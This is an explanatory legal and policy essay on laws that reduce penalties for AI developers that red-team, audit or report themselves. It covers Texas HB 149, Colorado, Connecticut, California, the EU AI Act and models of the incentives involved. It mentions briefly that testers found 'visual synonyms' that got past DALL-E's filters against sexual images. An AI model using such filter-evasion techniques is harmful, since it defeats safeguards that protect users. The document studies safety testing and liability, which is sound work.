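# Reduced penalties for AI developers that red-team and audit themselves

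## What the clauses reward, and why lawmakers offer the reward

An audit-based mitigation clause is a legal rule that lowers or removes a penalty because the offender tested, audited or reported itself. American environmental regulators have offered such terms to polluters since the 1990s, and legislators now write them into laws on artificial intelligence. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, for example, shields a developer from liability for a violation that it discovers through red-team testing. Lawmakers give up some punishment in the hope of getting more testing, quicker repairs and sometimes information that the state's own inspectors would never have found.

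Such a clause tries to influence how a company responds when its own testing finds a violation. Suppose a company sells a chatbot in a state that forbids chatbots to hold sexual conversations with children. Before an update, five employees spend a week posing as fourteen-year-olds. The model usually refuses to have sexual conversations with them, but sometimes it doesn't, and they find the same fault in the version already on sale. The company is therefore breaking the law, and only a small team knows. The team can write up the failures or just mention them informally to a manager. The company can pull the feature today or leave it until the next scheduled release, and it can report the violation to the attorney general or keep quiet and hope that no parent complains.

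### What testing leaves behind

The five employees were red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from that definition. People can red-team by hand, writing prompts and judging the answers, or use another model to generate the attacks. The testers may be staff or outsiders.

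OpenAI tells its outside testers to document what they find, usually in a set format. A typical entry includes the prompt, the model's answer, the category of the problem, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and how the tester chose that level. Staff then decide which entries fall under an existing company policy and whether they violate it. A breach of company policy is not necessarily a breach of law, so somebody, probably a lawyer, has to determine whether the law was broken before any clause applies.

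The developer may then fix the flaws that testers found. Testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found a class of "visual synonyms" that got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures, and the company strengthened those defences before release. Successful prompts often become the basis for later automated tests. One week of red-teaming can therefore leave a long record of what the testers tried, what failed, how bad they thought it was, what the engineers changed, and whether the change worked.

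Not every entry leads to a change. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that organisations need not address every risk their red teams identify. This is clearly right as product management but uncomfortable as legal advice, because a plaintiff would like to find an entry marked "high" with no repair beside it.

A self-audit is a company's own systematic check of its systems and practices against a law or standard. It starts from a list of requirements and identifies which ones the company fails to meet. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) divides the work into reviews of the model, the system around it and the company's governance, under a plan that the board approves. Few developers had promised anything so formal by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded developers' published safety policies,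 found internal audit almost entirely absent from them, though companies may do more than they publish. Still, legislators who reward self-audit are trying to establish a new practice, unlike those who reward red-teaming, which the large laboratories already do.

In an outside audit, the auditor has less to lose from a bad result than the developer does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define such an audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The report they propose would set out the audit's scope, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, its recommendations, and how much assurance a reader should take from it. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would see the full text, and everyone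 else would get a summary or a redacted version. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues against relying on self-assessment mainly because a company racing to release a product has an incentive to narrow its safety team's questions or hurry its approval. A clause that gives the same credit for "testing" whoever does it ignores this difference in incentives.

### Why a search can hurt the searcher

After the test, the chatbot company knows it is breaking the law, and a dated document proves that it knows. Courts tend to treat a knowing violation as worse than an unknowing one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that punitive damages, the extra sum a court awards to punish, depend on whether a company knew of a danger and shipped anyway. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation", they write, and they expect companies' chief lawyers to push for less of it. This is a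 prediction in a newspaper-style column, not a finding from a study of what lawyers have done. They also say defence lawyers will argue that a company that talked about dangers and worked to reduce them looks better in court than one that never looked for them.

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lends the worry some support. New York University's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, an NYU professor and expert witness in the case, cited internal tests in which Meta's AI chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time. The product was unreleased, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). If so, Meta ran the tests before release, when anyone would want a company to run them.

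In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million, Fortune (2026) reported. The state had accused the company of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. In August a judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to keep its chatbots out of romantic or sexualised exchanges with minors in the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. The case was mainly about social networks, and nobody can say how much the chatbot tests contributed to either figure. The successful accusation was also about concealment rather than testing. But lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed that the state's expert could draw on tests Meta had run on itself.

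*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) starts from an older version of this fear, the complaint that firms audit their own pollution too rarely because they expect the findings to be used against them. The paper treats this as a two-tiered problem in which the law has to make a firm want to comply and also want to find out whether it complies. A heavy fine encourages compliance but may discourage auditing, depending on how large the fine is and how likely someone else is to find the violation.

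*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) recounts the different approaches American lawmakers tried. Several states created an audit privilege, a rule that keeps self-audit records from serving as evidence against the company. Others considered immunity for firms that reported and corrected their own violations. The federal government chose to reduce the punishment instead. In *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), the US Environmental Protection Agency offered to drop or sharply cut the "gravity" part of a civil penalty, which reflects how serious the offence was, and not to recommend criminal prosecution, for firms that disclosed and corrected their violations on stated conditions. This kind of mitigation clause lowers the penalty without keeping the audit records out of evidence. A legislature can adopt a mitigation clause, a privilege, or both.

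AI developers already have reasons to test their models without the promise of a reduced penalty. OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers for its frontier releases since 2022, as Ahmad and colleagues describe, and it started without any penalty credit. A model that fails in public costs its developer money whatever the law provides, and Brundage and colleagues expect rigorous audits to win customers. But a red team can work for months without examining any question whose answer might reveal a violation of the law. So a clause, if it has any effect, probably changes what large developers test for, how frankly they write up the results, and whom they tell, more than whether they test at all.

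### Four things to pay for

The full title of the EPA's policy lists discovery, disclosure, correction and prevention, and the EPA (2007) kept all four when it restated the policy's purpose. The four are easy to confuse, but differences between them soon appear in practice. In AI laws, prevention mostly means running a risk programme.

If the chatbot company tests every month under a respectable procedure, misses the fault, and learns of it from an angry parent, a clause that rewards *running a programme* still helps it. A good argument for this is that a firm that searched honestly and found nothing did what the law is meant to encourage. Pfaff and Sanchirico likewise propose making the fine depend on how hard the firm investigated. But a regulator can observe a firm's procedure more easily than its effort.

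A clause that rewards *finding* a violation gives that company nothing, since the parent found it. It does help a company whose red team found the fault and, unless the clause requires more, it helps even if the company then ignored the team's report for a year and kept selling the chatbot. Discovery is valuable because companies usually act on what they find, and a legislature that rewards discovery alone is trusting them to do so.

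Rewarding repair comes closer to what the public cares about, which is stopping the harm. But such a reward may not encourage testing. If a company can earn it by fixing a fault after the attorney general writes, it has little reason to look for the fault sooner.

*Reporting*, or self-disclosure, is the only one of the four steps that tells the regulator about a violation it did not know of. It is also the most dangerous step for the company, because a report to one agency may attract other agencies and private plaintiffs. Lawmakers who want reports will probably have to offer more for them than for any other step, or make them a condition of the whole credit, as the EPA did.

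A legislature that rewards a programme also has to define what counts as one, and it usually adopts an existing definition. The most familiar source is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. This voluntary guidance groups the work of handling AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 applies the framework to systems that produce content such as text and images, listing twelve risks and suggested actions for them. The Texas Legislature names this profile and also accepts other recognised frameworks. NIST issues no certificate for either document and sets no pass mark, so it could be quite unclear in a dispute whether a company "substantially complied".

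ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation runs its AI work. Independent certifiers can check a company against these requirements, which makes compliance easier to prove in court. But the certificate covers only the management system, and a well-managed company can still release a chatbot that fails when fourteen-year-olds use it.

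### The legal form of the credit

Whatever a clause rewards, the drafters must also choose how the reward reaches the company. They have four main forms to pick from.

| Form | How it works | Where it leaves the company |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defence | The defendant normally has to prove the facts that the law lists | Not liable, even if the state proves the violation |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court takes something as true, such as reasonable care, until the other side disproves it | Ahead at the start, but still able to lose |
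| Mitigating factor | A court or regulator may weigh the company's conduct when it sets the penalty | Liable, perhaps for less |
| Cure period | The company has a fixed time after notice to fix the violation | Safe from a penalty if it fixes the violation in time |

An affirmative defence offers the most protection in theory, but the company has to prove it with documents. To show that its own red team found the fault, the chatbot company must produce the red team's records, including any entries it would prefer to keep private. A presumption spares it some of that work at the outset but gives weaker protection, since an attorney general who obtains one damaging memo may be able to rebut it.

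A mitigating factor gives a company only a weak reason to look for problems, because the company must decide whether to test long before a judge decides how much the testing reduces the penalty, and the reduction may be zero. An agency can lessen this uncertainty by announcing in advance how it will use its discretion. The EPA did roughly this with its policy, which *Big Field, Small Potatoes* notes was technically a guideline for government officials. Firms could still read the policy and make plans based on it.

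The cure period differs from the other clauses because it starts with the regulator's letter and requires no earlier search. If it is generous enough, it may even discourage testing, since a developer has less reason to pay people to look for a violation when the state will point it out and then allow time to fix it.

### The other safe harbour

In law, a safe harbour is a set of conditions that protects a company from liability or penalty, and some of the clauses above fit that description. AI researchers often use the term to mean something else. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is about outsiders who test models after release. Leading AI companies' terms of service forbade much of this work, and companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. The paper proposed that developers promise a legal safe harbour, meaning they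 would not take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow agreed disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, meaning they would not lock those researchers out.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a security company that connects organisations with outside testers, published a standard text based on a similar idea. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The protection covers only systems the organisation owns or controls. CyberScoop traces the idea partly to the US Justice Department, which announced four years earlier that it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research.

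These arrangements are promises by the developer that protect the researcher, mostly from the developer itself. An audit-based mitigation clause protects the developer from the state and rests on a statute or an official policy. A developer could sign HackerOne's text and still owe the full fine for what the researchers found. The two kinds of protection overlap in Texas, where the legislature also counts a violation as discovered when the developer learns of it through feedback from another person. On the face of it, a developer could therefore get the same credit for a violation an outside researcher reported by email as for one its own red team found.

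## What the AI laws say: triggers, conditions and size of the credit

In Texas, a company that finds its own violation can escape liability entirely. Colorado passed a stricter version of this rule in 2024 and repealed it in 2026, before it took effect. Connecticut and California let a court weigh an employer's bias testing when a worker or job applicant complains of discrimination. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a regulator setting a fine may consider, among other factors, whether the company reported its own violation.

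| Law | Who can use it | Trigger | Other conditions | What it saves | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149, in force since January 2026 | Anyone the attorney general sues under the Act | Discovering the violation through testing, feedback, state guidelines or internal review | None for testing; internal review also needs substantial compliance with a recognised framework | All liability under the Act, on a literal reading | Unstated, probably the company |
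| Colorado SB 24-205, repealed before taking effect | Anyone the attorney general sued under the Act | Discovering the violation through red-teaming, feedback or internal review | A cure, and compliance with a recognised framework | All liability in the attorney general's action | The company |
| Connecticut SB 5, testing clause in force since October 2026 | Employers facing a discrimination complaint | Evidence of anti-bias testing or similar efforts | None fixed; the court may look at how good the testing was and what followed | Whatever the court or commission allows | In practice, the employer |
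| California employment rules, in force since October 2025 | Employers facing a discrimination claim | The same evidence, or the lack of it | None fixed; much the same qualities count | Whatever the court allows | In practice, the employer |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Reporting the violation, cooperating, having safeguards, limiting the harm | None fixed | Some or all of the fine, at the regulator's discretion | The regulator weighs the facts; the company supplies most of them |
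| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Commitments in a code of practice or to the European Commission | None fixed | Part of the fine, at the Commission's discretion | As under Article 99 |

### Texas: "discovers a violation"

The defence in Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the Act as passed, takes up part of one sentence. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it "discovers a violation of this chapter" through any of the following:

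- feedback from a developer, a deployer (a company that puts an AI system into use) or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, which expressly includes adversarial and red-team testing;
- following the guidelines of the relevant state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework.

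Developers and deployers can both use the defence. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. State agencies can punish companies they license, but only after a finding of violation in the attorney general's case, so a company that wins on this defence probably escapes those sanctions too.

Lawyers have read the framework condition differently, partly because the drafters put it before the words it qualifies. Texas Civil Justice League's *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee* treated substantial compliance with the NIST profile as sufficient on its own. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a law firm's summary, applied the condition only to internal review. The law firm's reading is right, because the House committee's own account, in Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, puts the condition directly after the internal review process. So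 following the NIST profile does not by itself excuse a violation, and a company whose red team finds the violation does not need a framework. A company without one will therefore want to describe whatever it did as a test.

The defence doesn't require the company to fix the violation or report it to anyone. It also doesn't set a deadline for the discovery or require any records. A developer whose red team finds a violation could file away the team's report, keep selling the product without fixing it, and still meet the wording of the defence.

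It is unclear whether the legislators meant to drop the duty to cure. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* gave an affirmative defence to a company that "discovers and cures an identified violation". In its rewrite, the House committee deleted the affirmative defence, moved the list of discovery routes into the section on penalties, and left out the words "and cures". The committee's comparison of the two versions describes the routes as "substantially similar" and doesn't mention this omission. Perhaps nobody noticed it, or perhaps the drafters thought the separate cure period covered the point.

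There are reasonable arguments on both sides. The text requires only discovery, and the legislature removed a proposed duty to cure. But the Act also requires courts to construe it broadly to promote its purposes, one of which is to protect people from known risks of AI. Excusing a company that knowingly leaves a violation in place works against that purpose. The attorney general could also argue that discovery excuses only the violation up to that point, and that a company that knowingly continues it commits a new one. This seems to be the state's best argument, because the Act has a separate daily penalty for a "continued violation".

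The clause also doesn't require the company to find the violation before the state does. On the loosest reading, a company could receive the attorney general's letter, run a test that confirms the problem, and claim to have discovered it by testing. A judge would be very unlikely to accept this reading, since almost any defendant could then qualify, but a few more words in the statute would have ruled it out.

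Commentators disagree even about what to call the clause. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) calls it a safe harbour. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) describes affirmative defences. *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) tells lawyers that companies which follow the NIST framework, or find violations by testing, receive a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. That doesn't match the statute, which gives the presumption to everybody, whether or not they have tested anything. The chapter doesn't impose a duty of reasonable care anywhere else, so it is unclear what the presumption is for.

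The name matters mainly because it affects who has to prove the discovery. The Act does not assign this burden, but a court will probably put it on the company, as with an ordinary affirmative defence, because the company holds the records of its own tests. Driscoll's advice to keep records is sound on any of these readings.

### What a Texas red team could find

Most of the Act's prohibitions depend on intent, and ordinary flaws in a model are unintended. A company may not develop or deploy a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It may not build one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone are not enough to show that intent. A developer also may not intentionally make or distribute a system that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child.

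The chatbot company whose five employees posed as fourteen-year-olds would probably not be breaking this Act, and so would not need a defence under it. Its chatbot talked to supposed children but did not pose as a child, and the company had been trying to make it refuse.

Testing could still reveal an intentional violation in a few ways. In a large company, one team may deliberately build something another team would have forbidden. A deployer may test a system it has bought and learn that the maker designed it to do something unlawful. And an accidental flaw becomes harder to call accidental once the company has a report about it and keeps selling the system. The defence could be useful in that last situation because it would stop the test from creating liability, and fear of that liability deters companies from looking for flaws. Nothing in the committee's analysis suggests that this was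 the aim.

The defence also matters only if a violation reaches the public, either because the developer missed it or released the product anyway. The attorney general cannot collect a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed, so a developer that finds and fixes a violation before release has no fine to defend against.

### What the Texas defence saves

Before suing, the attorney general must send the company a written notice identifying the provisions at issue, and then wait 60 days. The state can't sue if the company cures the violation in that time and sends a written statement. The statement must confirm the cure, include documents showing how it was done, and confirm any changes to internal policies needed to prevent further violations. Shook, Hardy & Bacon note that this right to cure has no expiry date.

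A company that does not cure its violations faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each one the court considers curable, and the same for breaking its written statement. The penalty is $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation the court considers uncurable, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continued violation. The state can also recover its legal fees and investigation costs.

Suppose the product team at a companion-app company deliberately builds a character who claims to be sixteen and takes part in sexual text conversations. The company's red team finds the character after release and writes a report, but nobody acts on it. A user complains, the attorney general sends a notice, and the company still does nothing. A court finds one curable violation that continued for 100 days. If the court adds the daily penalty to the basic one, the company owes between $210,000 and $4,012,000, but if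 the defence is read literally, it owes nothing.

Suppose the company had never tested the app, but removed the character on the 59th day after the notice and sent in its statement. It would also pay nothing. If a company can and will fix a violation within 60 days, having tested makes no difference to the penalty. The defence saves a company money when it could have cured the violation and didn't, a failure no legislature would choose to reward.

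The credit also saves developers money when a violation can't be cured, and the case for it is stronger there. If a user has already acted on a chatbot's encouragement to hurt somebody, fixing the chatbot doesn't undo the injury. A developer that had looked for the problem, found it and was working on it might still save $80,000 to $200,000 per violation.

The total depends on what a court counts as one violation, which the Act doesn't define. If a court treated 300 conversations as 300 uncurable violations, the total would be $24 million to $60 million, enough to matter even to a large laboratory. If it counted one violation per product, the total would be far less than the cost of running a serious red team.

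It is also uncertain whether a court could issue an injunction, an order to stop doing something, against a defendant that "may not be found liable". The attorney general can seek one in the same kind of action, but the defendant could argue that without liability there is no basis for the order. If that argument succeeded, the state could not use the Act to stop a violation that the company had found and ignored. A court would probably try to avoid that result, perhaps by reading "liable" as referring only to the money penalty.

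### No court reading so far

Driscoll reported that by June 2026 nobody had been sued or penalized under the Texas Act, and that the state's new AI council had issued no guidance. Driscoll also pointed out that the legislature does not meet again until 2027, so it cannot fix the wording before then.

On 23 October 2026 the attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His office accused the company of encouraging suicide among vulnerable people, among other things (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The AI Act prohibits intentional encouragement of suicide. However, Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification* describes a complaint under two other statutes, the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law on children's online safety, and does not mention the AI Act. Paxton is asking for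 $10,000 per violation of the Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

His choice makes sense because the consumer law requires less proof than the AI Act's intent standard, as Driscoll had noted months earlier. It also lets the state avoid the testing defence, which covers only actions under the AI Act's own penalty section. Klibanoff reports that the attorney general had already used consumer protection law against Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox within the previous year, in lawsuits or settlements. A lawyer advising a developer in Texas could not promise that red-teaming will protect it from the attorney general, because he has so far preferred statutes that the defence doesn't cover.

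### Colorado: find it, fix it, follow a framework

Colorado's 2024 Act, SB 24-205, already included the condition that Texas dropped. The Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or housing. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It treated a violation as a deceptive trade practice, for which Colorado law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

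A company had an affirmative defence against the attorney general if it discovered *and cured* the violation as a result of feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or red-teaming, or internal review. It also had to comply otherwise with a recognised risk framework, such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001. Under the Act, the company had to prove that it met both conditions. The Texas bill as introduced borrowed much of this language, including the phrase "discovers and cures". According to Driscoll, its sponsor had modelled an earlier bill on Colorado's law.

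Separately from the defence, the Colorado Act required a developer to report discrimination found through its own testing. If the tests showed that a system in use had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, the developer had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knew of. The defence would then have protected a company that had fixed the problem. Together, these provisions come much closer than Texas's law to the EPA's combination of discovery, disclosure, correction and prevention. The obvious gap is that a developer that never tested might never learn anything it had to report, and would have needed the defence only if someone else found the violation.

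Colorado repealed the defence before it took effect, so it was never tested. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge went ahead. On 14 May the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed and rewrote the whole part of the state code that contained the defence (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) noted that the repeal came only weeks before the old Act's start date of 30 June. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

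Companies arguably lost little when the legislature removed the defence, because it existed mainly to soften a broad duty to prevent discrimination, and the legislature removed that duty too. Davis Wright Tremaine describe the new law as one about transparency, documentation and consumers' rights. Checking compliance with such a law means looking for missing notices and poor records, and red-teaming is poorly suited to finding missing notices. The old defence was also demanding. A company that had found the fault, fixed it and followed a recognised framework would have had a decent argument, even without the defence, that it had used reasonable care.

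Other legislatures lose more. Colorado's clause was a useful model because it made the credit depend on a repair, but they will now have no record of whether it led companies to test more, or whether the burden of proof made the defence useless in practice.

### Connecticut and California: testing as evidence

Connecticut and California give credit for testing in employment discrimination cases, so the benefit usually goes to the employer that used a tool rather than the developer that made it. The developer gains indirectly if employers prefer products with good test results.

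Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers have not been able to defend against a discrimination complaint by arguing that software made the decision. But a court or the state's human rights commission "may consider evidence of anti-bias testing" and of other attempts to prevent discrimination, according to the clause quoted in Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). Littler, an employment law firm, notes that the clause resembles a provision adopted earlier by California's Civil Rights Council, which writes that state's employment discrimination rules. The California provision has been in force since October 2025.

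Both states consider the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response. For example, if a test shows that an employer's screening software passes 50% of white job applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6. That is well below the four-fifths (0.8) that American federal agencies have long used as a rough warning sign.

A court looking at *quality* might ask whether the sample was large enough and whether the applicants had comparable qualifications. *Efficacy* concerns whether the employer's efforts could detect or reduce bias. *Recency* matters because the vendor may have replaced the model since the test. A test for racial bias alone would be narrow in *scope* if the complaint is about age or disability.

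The next factors are the test's result and the employer's response. The record helps an employer that adjusted the software, tested it again and raised the ratio to 0.9, but if the employer read the report and changed nothing, the same record helps the applicant who is suing. Texas has no equivalent, because its defence, read literally, depends on how the company discovered the violation and not on what it did next. Connecticut and California use better criteria, but their outcomes are less predictable, and an employer's own test may become evidence against it.

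Avoiding this problem by not testing is risky under California's rule, because a lack of evidence of testing is also relevant in court. Summaries of Connecticut's law differ on whether it does the same. Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions* quotes the words "or lack of evidence", but BABL AI, an AI audit firm that gives the operative text, quotes the clause without them, as does Law and the Workplace. Mondaq's wording may come from an earlier draft. Without those words, a Connecticut employer that has never tested loses a possible argument but does not clearly give its opponent one, though a judge may still notice the absence of testing.

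Lawyers also disagree about whether evidence of testing affects liability or only the remedy. Ogletree Deakins, another employment firm, call it a mitigating factor, which suggests that it affects the remedy after a finding of discrimination. Littler write that courts or agencies may consider it in deciding liability. Littler's view seems more natural, because the legislature put the clause in the discrimination statutes themselves, next to the rule that using the software is no defence. If Littler are right, good testing could help an employer avoid liability altogether, for example by showing that it had no intent to discriminate.

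Connecticut also has a cure period, but for different duties. The attorney general enforces the new law's requirements, such as notice to workers and applicants, and BABL AI report a 60-day cure period for violations before 31 December 2027. The period doesn't apply to discrimination claims, which workers and applicants can still bring themselves, as Ogletree Deakins point out.

### The European Union: factors in a fine

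The EU's AI Act lists factors for the regulator to consider when setting a fine, with separate lists for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It contains no defence for a company that finds its own violation.

Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, national authorities can fine companies that supply or use AI systems up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other violations. Small companies face the lower of the two figures. When deciding whether to fine a company and how much, the authority considers all relevant circumstances. Those the article lists include how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, whether it was intentional or negligent, what technical and organisational measures the company had in place, how far it cooperated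 to fix the violation, and what it did to limit the harm.

Another factor is how the authority learned of the violation, in particular whether the company reported it and to what extent. This directly rewards self-disclosure, which none of the American clauses does. The EU's data protection law has a similar factor, and regulators have treated a voluntary report, made before they knew of the problem, as a possible reason for a lower fine. They generally give no credit for a report that the law already required. If AI regulators take the same approach, a developer will get no credit for reporting a serious incident that it had to report.

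A company that tests, finds a violation and reports it quickly does well on several of the Article 99 factors, but if it stays quiet, it may have turned a negligent violation into an intentional one. The article therefore gives a company that has found a violation a reason to report it, though a nervous company might still prefer not to look. The article attaches no percentage to any factor, so nobody can calculate the credit in advance.

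Much of this will stay theoretical until the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, no one can be fined under these rules, so there is no fine for a testing credit to reduce. Authorities have been able to impose fines for prohibited practices since August 2025.

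Article 101 matters more to frontier developers because the European Commission has been able to use it against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article's list of considerations is much shorter, covering the nature, gravity and duration of the violation and whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate. It doesn't include whether the provider found or reported the violation itself, although the Commission could perhaps consider this under proportionality.

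The Commission must, however, take account of commitments that the provider has made to the Commission during an investigation or in a code of practice. The main code dates from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Under its safety chapter, makers of the most capable models commit to evaluating them for severe risks and reporting serious incidents, so a signatory has promised to do much of what an audit-based mitigation clause is meant to encourage. But Article 101 refers to commitments *made*, and doesn't specify how much a signature should reduce a fine or what happens if the provider signs and then does the work badly. A sensible regulator would give little credit for a broken promise and might treat it as a reason for a higher fine.

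The Act also requires the makers of these most capable models to carry out adversarial testing. Because they must test anyway, the credit can at most affect how thoroughly they test and how much they tell the Commission.

A discretionary reduction can still be valuable when the fine is large. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million under Article 101. If the Commission cut that fine by a tenth because of the provider's record, the provider would save €60 million, about fifteen times the most that the Texas defence saved the companion-app company over its 100 days.

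## When testing and disclosing pays: the incentive worked out

A credit can get a company to test and report only if doing so leaves the company better off than not testing, or than fixing the fault and telling nobody. In the chatbot company example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the version on sale breaks the law. If the company doesn't test, the state has a 25% chance of catching a violation, and the fine is $10 million. A test costs $0.2 million and finds any violation. A repair costs another $0.3 million.

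A quiet repair makes the state less likely to find out, but there is still a 10% chance that it will, perhaps because a former employee talks. If it does, the fine doubles, because the red team's report proves that the company knew. If the company discloses instead, it pays the ordinary fine minus the credit. The numbers are hypothetical, and the example assumes that the company cares only about its average cost.

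| What the company does | How the cost adds up | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 20% × 25% × $10m | $0.50m |
| Tests and repairs quietly | $0.2m + 20% × ($0.3m + 10% × $20m) | $0.66m |
| Tests, repairs and discloses, with a 75% credit | $0.2m + 20% × ($0.3m + $2.5m) | $0.76m |
| Tests, repairs and discloses, with a 90% credit | $0.2m + 20% × ($0.3m + $1m) | $0.46m |

The company does best by not testing if the credit is below 88%, and by testing and disclosing if it is higher. That threshold is probably higher than most legislators would guess. A company that has already found the violation will disclose once the credit passes 80%, because the reduced fine is then below $2 million, the average cost of keeping quiet (a 10% chance of paying $20 million). So at an 85% credit, companies that already knew of a violation would report it, but other companies would avoid testing. An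 official who saw only the reports might think the clause was working.

On these numbers, a literal reading of the Texas defence would make testing cheaper than not testing. A company that tests would face a cost of $0.20 million if it ignores what it finds and $0.26 million if it makes the repair.

### How large a discount buys a confession

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) provides the basic theory. In its model, a wrongdoer knows what he has done. The state examines people at random, catches him with probability *p*, and then fines him *s*. It also offers a smaller fine, *r*, to anyone who confesses before being examined. He will confess if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*, the average fine he would pay if he kept quiet.

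If the state sets *r* exactly equal to *p* × *s*, the expected penalty for wrongdoing stays the same, so the same people do it. But the state doesn't have to examine those who confess. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies are breaking the law and the state inspects a quarter of all companies, which takes 250 inspections. If the 200 confess, the state can inspect a quarter of the remaining 800 and save 50 inspections without weakening deterrence. Wrongdoers who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a certain fine instead of risking a larger one.

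The saving from self-reporting depends on how the state enforces the law. Kaplow and Shavell point out that police watching a road need about as many officers whether or not some drivers confess. Similarly, a state that ran automated probes against every chatbot on sale would save little if some developers reported themselves. Pfaff and Sanchirico add that an agency has to keep its inspectors even if everybody confesses, because a reduced penalty encourages confession only if offenders might otherwise be caught.

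The discount needed to produce a confession is *s* × (1 − *p*). For the chatbot company, with a 25% chance of detection, this is 75% of the fine. If the chance of detection were only 5%, the discount would have to be 95%. It is awkward that the best-hidden violations earn the biggest discounts, but a small discount on a fine that nobody expects to pay is worth very little. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too modest for this reason. They also suggested that some offenders underestimate the risk of getting caught, and that others don't know they have done anything wrong, such as a firm that doesn't realise one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance.

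An AI developer is often in that last position, and this is why the chatbot company needs more than 75%. At exactly 75%, its expected fines are the same whether it tests and discloses or stays ignorant, $0.50 million either way, but it also has to pay for the test and perhaps a repair. If *q* is the chance of a violation, *t* the cost of the test and *x* the cost of the repair, the credit that makes testing and disclosing better than not testing is

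1 − *p* + (*t*/*q* + *x*)/*s*

which here is 0.75 + ($1m + $0.3m)/$10m, or 88%. A larger fine helps only up to a point. Doubling it to $20 million lowers the required credit to 81.5%, but no fine, however large, brings it below 75%.

Rarer violations require a larger credit, because the company pays for the test every time and seldom finds anything. If the chance of a violation is 10% instead of 20%, the required credit is 98%. Below about 9%, even complete immunity doesn't make the test worth its cost. This makes the clauses less promising for rare but severe failures, though the fines for those would presumably be larger too.

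### When looking makes things worse

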